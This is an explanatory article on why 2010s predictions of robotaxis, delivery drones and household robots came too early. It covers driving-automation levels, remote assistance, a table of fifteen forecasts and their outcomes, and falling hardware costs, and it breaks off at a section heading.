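# Why 2010s predictions of self-driving cars and household robots came too early

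## What were self-driving cars and household robots supposed to do?

A self-driving car is a vehicle in which a computer steers, brakes and watches the road in place of a human driver. A household robot is a machine that does physical chores in a home. Engineers had worked on both for decades when, in the 2010s, executives, consultants, officials and some researchers began to predict that both would be in everyday use by about 2020. They were wrong by years. How wrong they were depends on how one interprets their predictions, because each term covered machines with very different abilities.

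Delivering a parcel shows the difference between the two jobs. A vehicle has to get through traffic to the kerb, and then something has to carry the box to the door. In metropolitan Phoenix, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, launched a service that delivers DoorDash orders. The car drives to the customer's address, but the customer has to walk out, unlock the boot with a phone and fetch the order.

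In 2019 Ford planned to use a legged robot to carry packages the last few metres from a driverless van to the doorstep. IEEE Spectrum's *Ford Self-Driving Vans Will Use Legged Robots to Make Deliveries* described the robot, a two-legged machine called Digit made by Agility Robotics, which would ride in the back of the van, climb steps and carry up to 20 kilograms. Ford's technology chief suggested that a driverless taxi could also deliver parcels between rides, according to MIT Technology Review's *Ford thinks robots and self-driving cars could team up to deliver packages*. He wanted a robot with legs because wheels fail at most front doors. In DBusiness' *Ford Looks to Robotics to Get Packages from Autonomous Delivery Vehicles*, he said that about 1 percent of US homes are wheelchair-accessible. People mainly wanted household robots to work inside the home, so a robot that only delivered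 to the doorstep would have done little of what they wanted.

### Level 4, Level 5 and the service area

The usual scale for driving automation runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The engineering association SAE International defines it in a standard first issued in 2014, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Up to Level 2 a person is driving, even if the car steers and brakes, because the person must constantly watch the road. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise were both Level 2 when Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, explained the scale in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). At Level 3 the system drives and the person may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system must get itself to safety without the person's help. Wendling gives the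 example of a failure on a bridge with no shoulder. A car that can usually pull over by itself but cannot guarantee a safe stop there is only Level 3.

Level 4 and Level 5 systems differ in where and when they can drive. In a one-page chart for the public, SAE International (2021) describes a Level 4 feature as one that drives under limited conditions and will not operate unless all of them are met, while a Level 5 feature can drive under all conditions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that no company yet claims to have Level 5. Brooks began building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992 and has reviewed his own technology forecasts every January since 2018.

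Engineers call the limits on a Level 4 system its operational design domain. A plainer name is its service area, which includes hours and weather as well as streets. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a feature designed for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. Brooks recalls that Cruise, the company with which General Motors first ran a regular driverless taxi service in San Francisco, used to shut down at a hint of fog, which is common there.

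A car's service area is often more informative than its level. A car that can park itself in a garage and come back out may be Level 4. Waymo's taxis are also Level 4, and by November 2025 they drove without a human driver across 260 square miles between San Francisco and San Jose. The standard assigns levels by the roles the human and the machine are designed to have, not by how well the machine drives, so a Level 4 car can in principle drive poorly.

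### Safety drivers and distant helpers

Companies usually test self-driving cars with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel and takes over when the system errs. A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no human driver on board, so a car with a safety driver doesn't qualify, even though it may cover thousands of miles without anyone touching the wheel. The taxi service that Tesla opened in Austin in June 2025 falls between the two. An employee sat in the front passenger seat and occasionally had to move over to drive, according to Brooks.

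After the safety driver leaves the car, people still support it remotely. In remote assistance, a distant human answers the vehicle's question or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps control. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that reaches roadworks with oddly arranged cones and sends a question to an employee. The employee looks through the car's cameras and confirms which lane is closed, and the car then plans its own way past. In teleoperation, a distant human controls the machine's movements directly. In the SAE International interview, Wendling illustrated the difference with a double-parked vehicle that a car can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. Wendling classed the car as Level 3 if someone in the operations centre steers it round with a joystick, which is remote driving, and as Level 4 if that person sends an instruction and the car carries out the manoeuvre.

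Companies differ on whether their remote staff can drive the vehicles. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for the driverless-truck company Aurora that its specialists can advise a truck but cannot drive it. Tesla replied that its staff can control a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo said that it has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but that nobody had used it outside training.

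Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for roughly every 43 cars. Even allowing for cars that are charging or parked, that is far too few people to be secretly driving them. The ratio doesn't show how often the cars request help, and all seven companies refused to disclose that figure, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

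People disagree about whether a car that requests remote advice is "driverless". Under the SAE definitions, it is. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent requests may be a problem for the economics of a large fleet but not for safety. He is more worried about a car that keeps driving without requesting help when it can't interpret its situation. Brooks thinks remote help falls short of what Level 4 promises, even if the car looks driverless to people on the street. The SAE definitions seem right about who is responsible for the driving, but Brooks seems right that the public had imagined a car that needed no human help. The line between advice and control can also blur in practice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation's finding that a Waymo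 car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent.

### From the family car to the taxi

The phrase "self-driving car" has changed meaning. Brooks recalls that it first suggested a privately owned car that would go wherever a family told it to. Today it suggests a taxi service like Uber or Lyft, but without drivers. The older idea remains in the standard as the "dual-mode vehicle", a car that its owner can drive or send empty to collect someone from the airport. In 2021 Wendling told SAE International that nobody had designed one. She considered it mainly a Level 5 idea, because a private car that drives itself only inside a fixed zone might not be commercially viable.

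A taxi company can operate within a fixed zone. It can decline trips that leave the zone, choose which city to enter next and keep staff to handle whatever the cars cannot do. Brooks reports that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. He took two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025 and found that the car chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him right at his house. A household that had bought a car to replace its driver would tolerate far fewer of these limits. The taxi was therefore the easier product to build, though still a hard one, and a 2015 forecast of "self-driving cars" can look better or worse depending on whether it meant taxis or privately owned cars.

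### Moving about, handling things, and transfer

Household work requires a robot both to move about, as when it crosses a room or avoids the dog, and to manipulate objects, which includes grasping, cutting, spreading, folding and inserting them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, reviewed what autonomous robots can do and found commercial services that relied on moving about, while most manipulation outside simple warehouse work remained in the laboratory. It explains that small errors matter less in moving about. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Manipulation is also harder because it requires contact. A car should touch only the road, but a robot folding a shirt has to touch the shirt, which then changes shape.

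The one household robot that sold in large numbers, the robot vacuum, avoids nearly all of this because it moves around but doesn't handle objects. *What the Home of the Future is Missing Today*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, contrasts single-purpose machines such as iRobot's Roomba with the general helper people know from cartoons, which goes straight from the laundry to the dishes. Even a single-purpose machine can fail. The article describes a friend of the writer who loved her Roomba for most of a year, until it ran into a mess the cat had left on the carpet.

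The variety of homes is the main obstacle for a general household robot. Siddharth Srivastava, a roboticist at Arizona State University, points out in the ASME article that traffic rules constrain what other road users may do, while a home has no lanes or traffic lights. People at home are unpredictable, floor plans differ, and every kitchen holds objects the robot has never encountered. The robot needs transfer, the ability to do a learned task with new objects or in a new place without retraining, because an owner who buys new pans or a different duvet will not want to train it again.

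Epoch AI found only a few tasks in which robots had been shown to transfer skills to new objects or settings. The robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door with a key, at about a fifth of human speed, but did not show it opening any other lock. The company's bedroom-tidying model came closer to what a buyer would mean by a household robot. The company trained it on data from around 104 homes and reports that it worked in homes and with objects outside that data, though often not on the first try.

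### Hardware against capability

Hardware is the sensors, processors, motors, batteries and body that one can buy and assemble. Capability is what the whole system does reliably in situations new to it. Better hardware may make a capability possible without providing it. Wendling told SAE International in 2021 that engineers could already automate a car's steering and speed, and that the tough part was detecting and responding to everything that happens on the road.

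Companies are selling humanoid robots well before the robots can reliably do household chores on their own. Epoch AI lists a $13,500 humanoid, the Unitree G1, that the Chinese company MindOn taught to water plants. It picks up the can, walks over and pours, but some of the water goes on the leaves and the floor. 1X's humanoid Neo costs $20,000 or $500 a month, but it did not appear to be working by itself when it watered plants on video. According to Brooks, humanoid companies' current plans for customers' homes all involve a person operating the robot remotely.

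The hardware was also unfinished, so a missing capability could have a mechanical cause as well as a software one. Brooks expects robot hands to remain far behind human hands beyond 2036, and he thinks walking humanoids will need new kinds of mechanical systems before people can safely stand near them.

### Demonstration, pilot, commercial service

A demonstration shows that a machine did something at least once, under conditions its makers chose. Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus has picked up a bag of rubbish, opened the lid of an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in. Epoch AI notes that the robot did not pull the bag out of an indoor bin, close it or carry it anywhere, and that the demonstration took place in a training warehouse. The capability gap is the difference between a demonstration like this and reliable use.

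In a pilot, real users try the machine within tight limits. At the end of 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox was at this stage, offering free rides to approved applicants in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. A commercial service routinely sells the machine's work, as Waymo does with its 400,000 rides a week. California's utilities commission authorises pilots and deployment separately, and Waymo holds authorisations for both, with and without a driver.

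However, a robot can be used commercially without being general-purpose. In the Epoch AI review, the strongest record of real-world laundry folding belongs to DYNA Robotics, whose robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. The clients accepted 99% of the work. Towels are flat and uniform, while a family's laundry also includes jeans, fitted sheets and jumpers turned inside out.

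### What makes a forecast gradable

Checking a forecast requires an event, a date and resolution criteria, which are the stated conditions under which the forecast counts as right or wrong. "Self-driving cars are just around the corner" has none of these. Brooks's list of predictions, published on 1 January 2018, gave events and dates. One entry predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo was running something very like that in San Francisco by the start of 2025. Brooks still hesitates to call himself wrong because people help the cars remotely, and the entry didn't specify whether such help was allowed.

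Epoch AI's laundry task shows how much detail good criteria need. It covers T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets and sweaters, allows the robot up to ten times as long as an average person would take, and requires folding that an average person would find satisfactory. People could still disagree about what counts as "satisfactory", but much less than they could about what counts as "a robot that does the laundry".

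A forecast also needs a probability, and Brooks gives none. Suppose someone in 2015 had given a 30 percent chance that, by the end of 2020, a company would sell rides to the public in ten US cities, with nobody in the driver's seat and with remote staff who could advise but not steer. A reader could check whether that forecast came true without asking the forecaster what it meant. With enough such forecasts, the reader could also check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About three in ten of the events rated at 30 percent should happen. A single missed deadline is weak evidence against a 30 percent forecast but strong evidence against one made without any doubt.

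## What was promised, by whom and for when?

Most of the well-known forecasts came from executives whose companies were building the machines. Others came from consultancies, a cabinet secretary and a government ministry. The table lists fifteen claims with target dates, how things stood when each date arrived, and how they stand in October 2026.

| Speaker | Date of claim | Claim | Deadline | State at the deadline | State in late 2026 |
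|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication | 2006 | A robot in every home | 2013 or 2020, depending on the account | Robot vacuums, no general helper | No general helper |
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | September 2012 | People able to experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Phoenix volunteers rode with an employee at the wheel | Waymo sells driverless rides in about 15 markets |
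| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | December 2013 | Drones deliver small parcels in half an hour | 2017–2018 | A small trial in England | Service near some US cities |
| Moley Robotics | April 2015 | A home robot kitchen for about £10,000 | 2017 | Not on sale | A luxury product, launched at £248,000 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy on any road | End of 2017 | Drivers had to watch the road | No Level 5 car |
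| Business Insider | Mid-2010s | 10 million self-driving cars, including driver-assistance cars | 2020 | True on its own definition | True on its own definition |
| Ford | August 2016 | Level 4 taxis in high volume, without steering wheels | 2021 | A few test taxis with safety drivers | Ford has closed the programme |
| Anthony Foxx, US Transportation Secretary | August 2016 | People able to get into an autonomous car | 2021 or sooner | Driverless taxis in part of metropolitan Phoenix | True in many cities |
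| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Almost none | A very small share |
| McKinsey | September 2016 | Autonomous vehicles deliver about 80 percent of parcels | About 2026 | Human couriers deliver nearly all | As at the deadline |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive | An owner reports a supervised drive to South Carolina |
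| Juniper Research | November 2016 | About 22 million self-driving cars | 2025 | Thousands of robotaxis | Still thousands |
| Honda | June 2017 | Level 4 technology for personal cars | About 2025 | No such Honda on sale | No such Honda on sale |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in big cities | 2019 | Tests with safety drivers | GM has stopped funding robotaxis |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | None | A small service, nowhere near a million |

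The predictions varied widely in what they required. Brin and Foxx said the public would be able to ride in self-driving cars, which came true on time or a few years late. Predictions of a large number of driverless cars, a specific share of all rides, or a car that could go anywhere missed by much more.

### When could the public ride in one?

On 25 September 2012 California's governor, Jerry Brown, rode to Google's headquarters in one of its self-driving cars and signed a law that allowed companies to test them on public roads. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience that they could "count on one hand" the years before people could experience the technology. The Mountain View Voice (2012) reported that Google planned for a broad group of its employees to try the cars within a year and for the general public to get them several years after that.

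Five years later, Google's project, by then Waymo, was giving rides to volunteers around Phoenix with an employee at the wheel, and was about to test cars there with nobody in the front. An employee in the back seat could stop the car but not steer it, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSVN. In October 2020, Waymo opened rides with no employee on board to the general public in part of the Phoenix area. Brin was about right if riding with a safety driver counts as an experience, and about three years early if it doesn't.

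At the same event, Brin also predicted that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade. By 2022 the public could buy driverless rides in part of Phoenix, but not driverless cars. This cautious forecast was more accurate than his bolder one, which people remember. Brin also said that the fleet had covered only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention by a human, and that this was not good enough. The person at the wheel still had to take over in construction zones.

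Foxx, who ran the US Department of Transportation under President Obama, made a similar claim in August 2016. He said people had been asking him for a couple of years when they could get into an autonomous car, and he had told them it could be five years or less. Waymo's Phoenix service met that deadline. But BuzzFeed News' headline, *Self-Driving Cars Will Go Mainstream In 5 Years, Transportation Secretary Says*, went well beyond what he said in the interview. "Mainstream" suggests that a large part of the public uses autonomous cars, while Foxx's answer would be true even if only one company offered rides in one suburb.

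He had been bolder a year earlier at the Frankfurt motor show, where he told a German newspaper that he expected driverless cars to be in use everywhere in the world within ten years, according to Driverless Future's *US Secretary of Transportation*. That had not happened by 2025. The Detroit Bureau reports that he was more careful after he left office, saying that fully autonomous vehicles were about five years away and would take at least 20 years to become the main form of transport. He was still putting the first cars about five years away, as he had before, and the 20 years he gave for widespread use have not yet passed.

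### Tesla's dates

Musk told Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, that Tesla would have complete autonomy in approximately two years, meaning a car that could drive in any condition and on any road. He called this "level 4", which was the top of the scale the US road-safety regulator used at the time. On the SAE scale, it is Level 5.

He attached two conditions: the car had to be less likely to crash than a human driver, and regulators had to approve it, which would take about another year, or five or more in some places. He therefore did not promise that Tesla owners would be allowed to sleep at the wheel in 2018. The technical part of the forecast included no such extra time, and it failed, because Tesla's Autopilot was still a Level 2 system at the end of 2017.

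Musk thought a good demonstration was still far from a product. In the same interview he said that "demoware is easy; production software is hard", and he dismissed a hacker's home-built self-driving car because 2,000 lines of code could not cover the world's billions of odd cases. Yet he badly underestimated the work needed, which he put at thousands of people working for two years. Korosec notes that only 15 months earlier Musk had said five or six years. That estimate pointed to 2019 or 2020, so he had moved his predicted date earlier as the work went on.

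In January 2016 Elon Musk wrote that within about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York. That October, while announcing that every new Tesla had the hardware for full autonomy, he said the company expected a car to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 (Fehrenbacher, 2016, *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*). In February 2018, after that deadline had passed, he said the drive could probably happen in three months, or six at most, according to Gizmodo. By March 2019 it still had not happened (Business Insider, 2019). At the end of 2025, eight years after the deadline, a Tesla owner reported crossing from Los Angeles to South Carolina without taking over from the car. He supervised from the driver's seat throughout, whereas Musk's 2016 promise had suggested a car that could make the trip by itself.

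Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* collects the dates Musk had given up to April 2019. In September 2013 he expected automation to cover 90 percent of miles within three years. He said full self-driving was three years away in June 2015 and two years away in December 2015. In April 2017 he said a car in which one could fall asleep was about two years away, and in November 2018 he expected full self-driving the next year. Over these more than five years, he never predicted a wait longer than three years, except for the five or six years that Korosec recorded.

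Musk gave the most famous number on 22 April 2019, at an investor event about autonomy, when he said that "next year for sure" Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road. He said the software would have all its features by the end of 2019, Tesla would be confident by the second quarter of 2020 that nobody in the car needed to pay attention, and some regulators would agree by the end of that year.

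Tesla had no taxi service, and Musk's million robotaxis were to be cars that customers already owned. According to Fortune (2019), he expected more than a million Teslas to have the necessary equipment by mid-2020 and to become autonomous when the company switched the feature on. The size of the fleet therefore depended on ordinary car sales, and Tesla did build its millionth car in March 2020. But none of them could work as a robotaxi until the software was ready. In October 2020 Tesla released a test version of its city-driving software to a small group of customers, who had to supervise it at all times.

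### General Motors, Ford, Lyft and Honda

The established carmakers mostly promised taxis within a service area, the easier product, and Ford and GM still missed their dates.

GM told investors on 30 November 2017 that it expected a "commercial launch at scale" in 2019 of cars that would carry passengers and goods in big cities with no human backup. It would not say how many vehicles it meant or which cities, according to the Associated Press. Dan Ammann, then GM's president, said that when GM removed the driver would depend on passenger safety, according to Fortune (2017). He also said GM would be ready in 2019 "if we continue on the current rate of change", and GM claimed exponential improvement over the previous 18 months, according to SupplyChainBrain.

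That condition shows that GM reached its date by extending a fast recent trend for up to two more years, into what Ammann called the most complex environments. A slower rate would excuse any delay, so investors learned little from the forecast unless they could check the rate themselves. GM's shares fell 1.6 percent that afternoon, and the Associated Press suggested that investors were unimpressed or had already priced in the cars. (Tesla's shares fell 3.9 percent around its 2019 event, which Fortune attributed to scepticism.) In July 2019 GM's subsidiary Cruise said it would miss that year's target. Cruise later ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, but GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

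Ford's promise was more exact. In a press release of 16 August 2016, reproduced in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), Ford said it intended to have a Level 4 vehicle in commercial operation in 2021, in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. The vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals and would be available in high volumes. Ford was then building up to a test fleet of about 30 cars. In December 2021 its partner Argo AI began offering rides in Miami through the Lyft app, in cars with steering wheels and safety drivers. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022.

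Other companies chose nearby dates. In late 2017 the supplier Delphi expected its system to be in commercial vehicles in limited areas in 2019, and Daimler was working with Bosch on autonomous taxis for 2020. Google had hoped to commercialise its cars by 2020, according to Korosec, and in Google's case the hope was reasonable. Electrek described Ford's 2021 target as typical of the car industry and later than the dates of Google and Tesla. These similar dates are weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts would have been, because each company was watching its rivals. GM, for example, told investors that it was important to be first.

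In an essay that *Exec* (Krisher, 2016) dates to 18 September 2016, Lyft's co-founder Zimmer wrote that autonomous vehicles would provide the majority of Lyft's rides within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025 (*Lyft Co-Founder*). In 2021 Lyft sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary. Lyft reported 828 million rides in 2024, or about 16 million a week. Even if all of Waymo's weekly rides in autumn 2026 were Lyft rides, autonomous cars would provide only about 3 percent of that weekly total. Most households in most big US cities still own a car.

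Yet Zimmer was right, and Musk wrong, about who would own the robotaxis. Musk expected people to rent out their own cars when they were not using them. Zimmer replied that people would not want to lend their cars to strangers, and that passengers would want the clean, well-maintained vehicles a company fleet could offer. Nearly all the robotaxis now on the road belong to fleets. Zimmer understood the business better than most, but this did not help him much in predicting when the cars would work, and his date was far off.

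Honda was more cautious. Its chief executive, Takahiro Hachigo, said in June 2017 that the company would have automated driving for highways in 2020 and would strive to establish Level 4 technology for personal cars by around 2025. According to Honda's summary of his speech (Honda, 2017), the highway system would change lanes without a command, and in traffic jams the driver would no longer have to monitor the surroundings. Honda obtained Japanese government approval for a Level 3 system in 2020 and began leasing 100 cars with it in Japan in March 2021, a few months after its 2020 target.

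The second step did not arrive by 2025, at least as anything a customer could buy. Honda had spoken of establishing the technology, not of selling it, so whether it missed its target is debatable. Honda was cautious partly in allowing eight years and partly in choosing wording that committed it to less.

### Ten million cars, or a few thousand?

Business Insider's estimate of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 was correct by its own definition, although it looks badly wrong. According to The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road*, the estimate counted any car with features that let it accelerate, brake and steer with limited or no interaction from the driver. Teslas and some Mercedes-Benz and Infiniti models already qualified. Business Insider expected fully autonomous cars to appear in 2019, with a person still behind the wheel for legal reasons, and truly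 driverless cars to appear in large numbers only well after 2020.

Canalys' *Level 2 autonomous driving Q4 2020 and full year 2020* (2021) counted 11.2 million cars sold worldwide with Level 2 features in 2020, 78 percent more than the year before. That implies about 6.3 million sales in 2019 and some 17 million over the two years, well above the forecast.

In early 2017, the World Economic Forum's *When will there be a self-driving car in your driveway?* repeated Business Insider's figure of 10 million self-driving cars "on the road" by 2020 but left out its definition of a self-driving car. Anyone who read only that sentence would picture 10 million cars with nobody driving. The headline about Foxx similarly overstated what he had promised.

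Juniper Research forecast something closer to the self-driving cars the public imagined. One edition of its study predicted almost 20 million fully autonomous vehicles by 2025, with consumers starting to adopt them in 2021, according to Automotive Fleet. The next edition raised this to about 22 million and expected factories to build 14.5 million in 2025, as reported in CleanTechnica's *Juniper Research* (2016). Juniper's forecast of only a few thousand vehicles in 2020 was reasonable, but its forecast for 2025 was too high by a factor of more than a thousand. At the end of that year, the driverless fleets in the United States and China had thousands of vehicles between them.

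In June 2016, a few months before Juniper's second edition, the research firm IHS Automotive forecast nearly 21 million self-driving cars on the world's roads by 2035. Fortune (2016) notes that even this was much higher than earlier estimates. Juniper expected roughly the same number by 2025. The IHS date is still nine years away, so nobody can judge that forecast yet, but the ten-year gap was already a sign in 2016 that nobody knew how fast adoption would go.

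### The robotaxis that exist

Waymo reached ten US metropolitan areas on 24 February 2026. By autumn it was operating in about 15 markets and selling over 500,000 rides a week, up from about 400,000 early in the year. It aims to reach a million a week by the end of December, which would mean nearly doubling its weekly rides in a few months. Waymo has missed fewer of its own dates than its rivals have of theirs, but this target is still a forecast.

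No other US company is near that scale. In January 2026 Tesla began running some of its Austin taxis without the employee in the front seat. Zoox builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, much like the one Ford described in 2016. Its rides were still free at the end of 2025 because it needed another federal exemption to charge for them.

The other large services are in China. Baidu said its Apollo Go taxis were providing 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, a number similar to Waymo's at the time. Pony.ai finished that year with more than 1,000 robotaxis. WeRide, another Chinese company, had begun driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi. All of these Level 4 services operate within fixed areas. Travellers can now use robotaxis in many large cities, roughly as Brin and Foxx said they would, but they cannot buy a car that will drive itself between any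 two addresses.

### Drones and pavement robots

Bezos gave his drone forecast on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 1 December 2013. He showed an eight-rotor aircraft that would carry a package of up to five pounds to a customer within half an hour. Packages in that weight range, he said, made up 86 percent of Amazon's deliveries. He said that US rules made deliveries by drone impossible before 2015 and that four or five years seemed possible. He also warned that years of work remained. His forecast was more guarded than most of the car forecasts, but it was still several years early.

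The film he showed left out the hardest part of the service, which is finding a clear place to put the package down without hitting a washing line, a dog or a child. Amazon made its first delivery to a customer in December 2016, in a small trial near Cambridge, England. It began regular deliveries in two US towns only at the end of 2022. By the end of 2025 it was flying from sites in several states, but customers had to live near a site and have a suitable place for the drop, and orders still could not weigh more than five pounds.

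McKinsey made the largest claim about parcels. Its September 2016 report on the last mile, *Parcel delivery*, predicted that autonomous vehicles, including drones, would deliver about 80 percent of all items within roughly ten years. In cities, driverless vans fitted with lockers would do most of the work. Customers would get a message when the van was arriving, then come out and open the right locker. This avoided the problem of getting the box to the door by leaving it to the customer, as Waymo and DoorDash now do in Phoenix. Ten years later, people still deliver nearly all parcels.

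Amazon also tested a pavement delivery robot called Scout, a six-wheeled machine about the size of a picnic cooler. It introduced Scout in a suburban county north of Seattle in January 2019 and later extended the tests to California, Georgia and Tennessee. An employee walked alongside the robot in the early trials. Scout could not climb steps, so customers had to come out to meet it. Amazon ended the field tests in October 2022 and said that parts of the programme were not meeting customers' needs.

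Ford planned to have Digit, a legged robot made by Agility Robotics, carry packages from a driverless van to the customer's door. The plan depended on both the van and the robot working. Ford bought two of the robots in early 2020, but the van never entered service, and Agility found other customers. Digit now moves plastic bins in warehouses, where the floors are flat and the bins are all alike.

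Other delivery machines have done better by staying where conditions suit them. Starship Technologies, whose small wheeled robots began on university campuses and in quiet towns, had made more than 9 million deliveries by October 2025, mostly of meals and groceries. Zipline, which started by flying blood to clinics in Rwanda, passed 2 million drone deliveries in early 2026. Both are real businesses, but these totals cover about a decade of work. McKinsey's forecast was about the parcel market, where carriers in the United States alone handle more than 20 billion parcels a year.

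### Robots for the home

Forecasts for household robots were fewer and vaguer. An influential early one was "A Robot in Every Home", an essay by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates in the January 2007 issue of *Scientific American*. Gates compared robotics with the personal-computer industry of the mid-1970s, when hobbyists were building machines with few uses and no common standards. He expected robots to become a nearly universal part of daily life, and he thought many of them would look nothing like humans. He gave no year, but his comparison implied a timetable, because readers knew how quickly computers had spread after the 1970s.

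Gates wrote that South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013. Newspaper accounts from 2006 gave the target as around 2020. By either date, many Korean homes had a robot vacuum, but none had a general helper. The ministry had not defined what would count as a robot, so an official could have claimed the vacuums as a partial success.

A series of demonstrations made a household helper seem close. At the Technical University of Munich in 2011, two wheeled robots with arms, James and Rosie, made popcorn on a stove and prepared a sandwich. The researchers were studying how a robot can turn a loose instruction into the many small actions it requires, and they did not promise a product. The robots worked in the laboratory's kitchen with ingredients and utensils the researchers had provided. They did not have to work in an unfamiliar kitchen,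 shop, wash up, or cope with people walking through and moving things.

Moley Robotics, a London company, planned to sell a robot kitchen for the home in 2017 for about £10,000, with a library of some 2,000 recipes. At the Hannover trade fair in April 2015 it showed a prototype with two robot arms and human-like hands, which cooked a crab bisque by repeating the recorded movements of Tim Anderson, a winner of the television contest *MasterChef*. The prototype could not see, so its hands would go to the same position whether or not the pan was there. Someone had to prepare the ingredients and put everything in exactly the right place beforehand, work that takes up much of a cook's time. The kitchen went on sale in December 2020, three years late, at £248,000.

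Robots on sale in 2026 vary widely in price. In 2025, the Chinese company Roborock launched a $2,599 robot vacuum with a small folding arm that can pick up a sock or another light object and put it away. This is a modest step from moving around to handling objects. The $13,500 Unitree G1 is meant for researchers and developers to program, and a household that bought one would have to teach it every chore.

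1X's $20,000 humanoid, Neo, is the closest thing to the household robot that people expected in the 2010s. The company opened orders in October 2025 and promised the first deliveries for 2026. 1X says Neo can do some simple jobs by itself, such as opening a door. For a chore it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee operates it remotely and sees the home through its cameras. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried Neo before the launch, a person was controlling it remotely during every chore she saw, including fetching water and loading a dishwasher.

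## How much did the hardware improve, and why was that expected to suffice?

Neo's arms, cameras and hands could load a dishwasher, at least slowly, when a person controlled them, but the robot could not do it on its own. Many engineers of the 2000s and early 2010s had thought that weak computers and expensive parts were holding robots back, and that useful machines would follow when both improved. Over the next two decades the parts improved greatly.

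### What became cheaper

| Hardware | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Laser range-finder for research robots | About $10,000, early 2000s | About $2,000, 2007 |
| Lidar for cars | About $75,000, around 2010 | Under $200, 2025 |
| Battery pack, per kilowatt-hour | Over $1,100, 2010 | $108, 2025 |
| Robot with two arms | About $400,000, 2010 | $13,500 to $20,000, 2025 |
| Computing in a car, simple operations per second | 144 trillion, 2019 | About 1,000 trillion on one chip, 2025 |

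Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. The $75,000 device was a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that the Californian company Velodyne sold to many early self-driving projects. In January 2017, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said his company had cut the cost of such a sensor by more than 90 percent. The Chinese company Hesai makes the under-$200 unit for ordinary cars. It covers only the area ahead, while a robotaxi needs several lidars to cover every direction, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. Even so, most of the dollar savings had come by early 2017, nearly four years before Waymo opened driverless rides to the public.

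Indoor robots could use a simpler laser scanner. In *Robots, After All* (2003), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that the best one cost $5,000 and expected the price to fall only slowly. In *A Robot in Every Home* (2007), Gates reported that laser range-finders cost about $2,000. In 2010 Neato Robotics began selling a complete robot vacuum, including its spinning laser, for $399.

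The battery prices come from BloombergNEF's annual surveys. Cheaper batteries made electric cars affordable, but a household robot has to carry its battery, and the energy a battery stores per kilogram rose much more slowly than its price fell. Boston Dynamics' $75,000 four-legged robot, Spot, runs for about 90 minutes on a charge, and the Unitree G1 for about two hours. Short battery life matters less in a home than outdoors, because a socket is usually nearby.

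The $400,000 robot was the PR2, which the Californian research company Willow Garage began selling in 2010. It had a wheeled base, two arms with grippers, and cameras and lasers. James, one of the two robots that made popcorn in Munich, was a PR2. A laboratory can now buy nearly thirty Unitree G1s for the price of one PR2, although the G1 is much lighter and the basic version comes without dexterous hands.

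Cheap robot bodies and sensors let many more laboratories and start-ups run many more experiments, but they did not supply the software. A lidar returns a distance for each pulse, and a program then has to group those distances into objects, decide which of them is a child, guess where the child will go and choose how hard to brake. A cheaper lidar lets a company put sensors on more cars and record more streets, but the program still has to do every step, and someone has to find a method that turns the recordings into reliable driving. A kitchen robot needs similar records of arms and hands doing chores, and in 2010 almost nobody had them on a useful scale.

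### The argument from hardware

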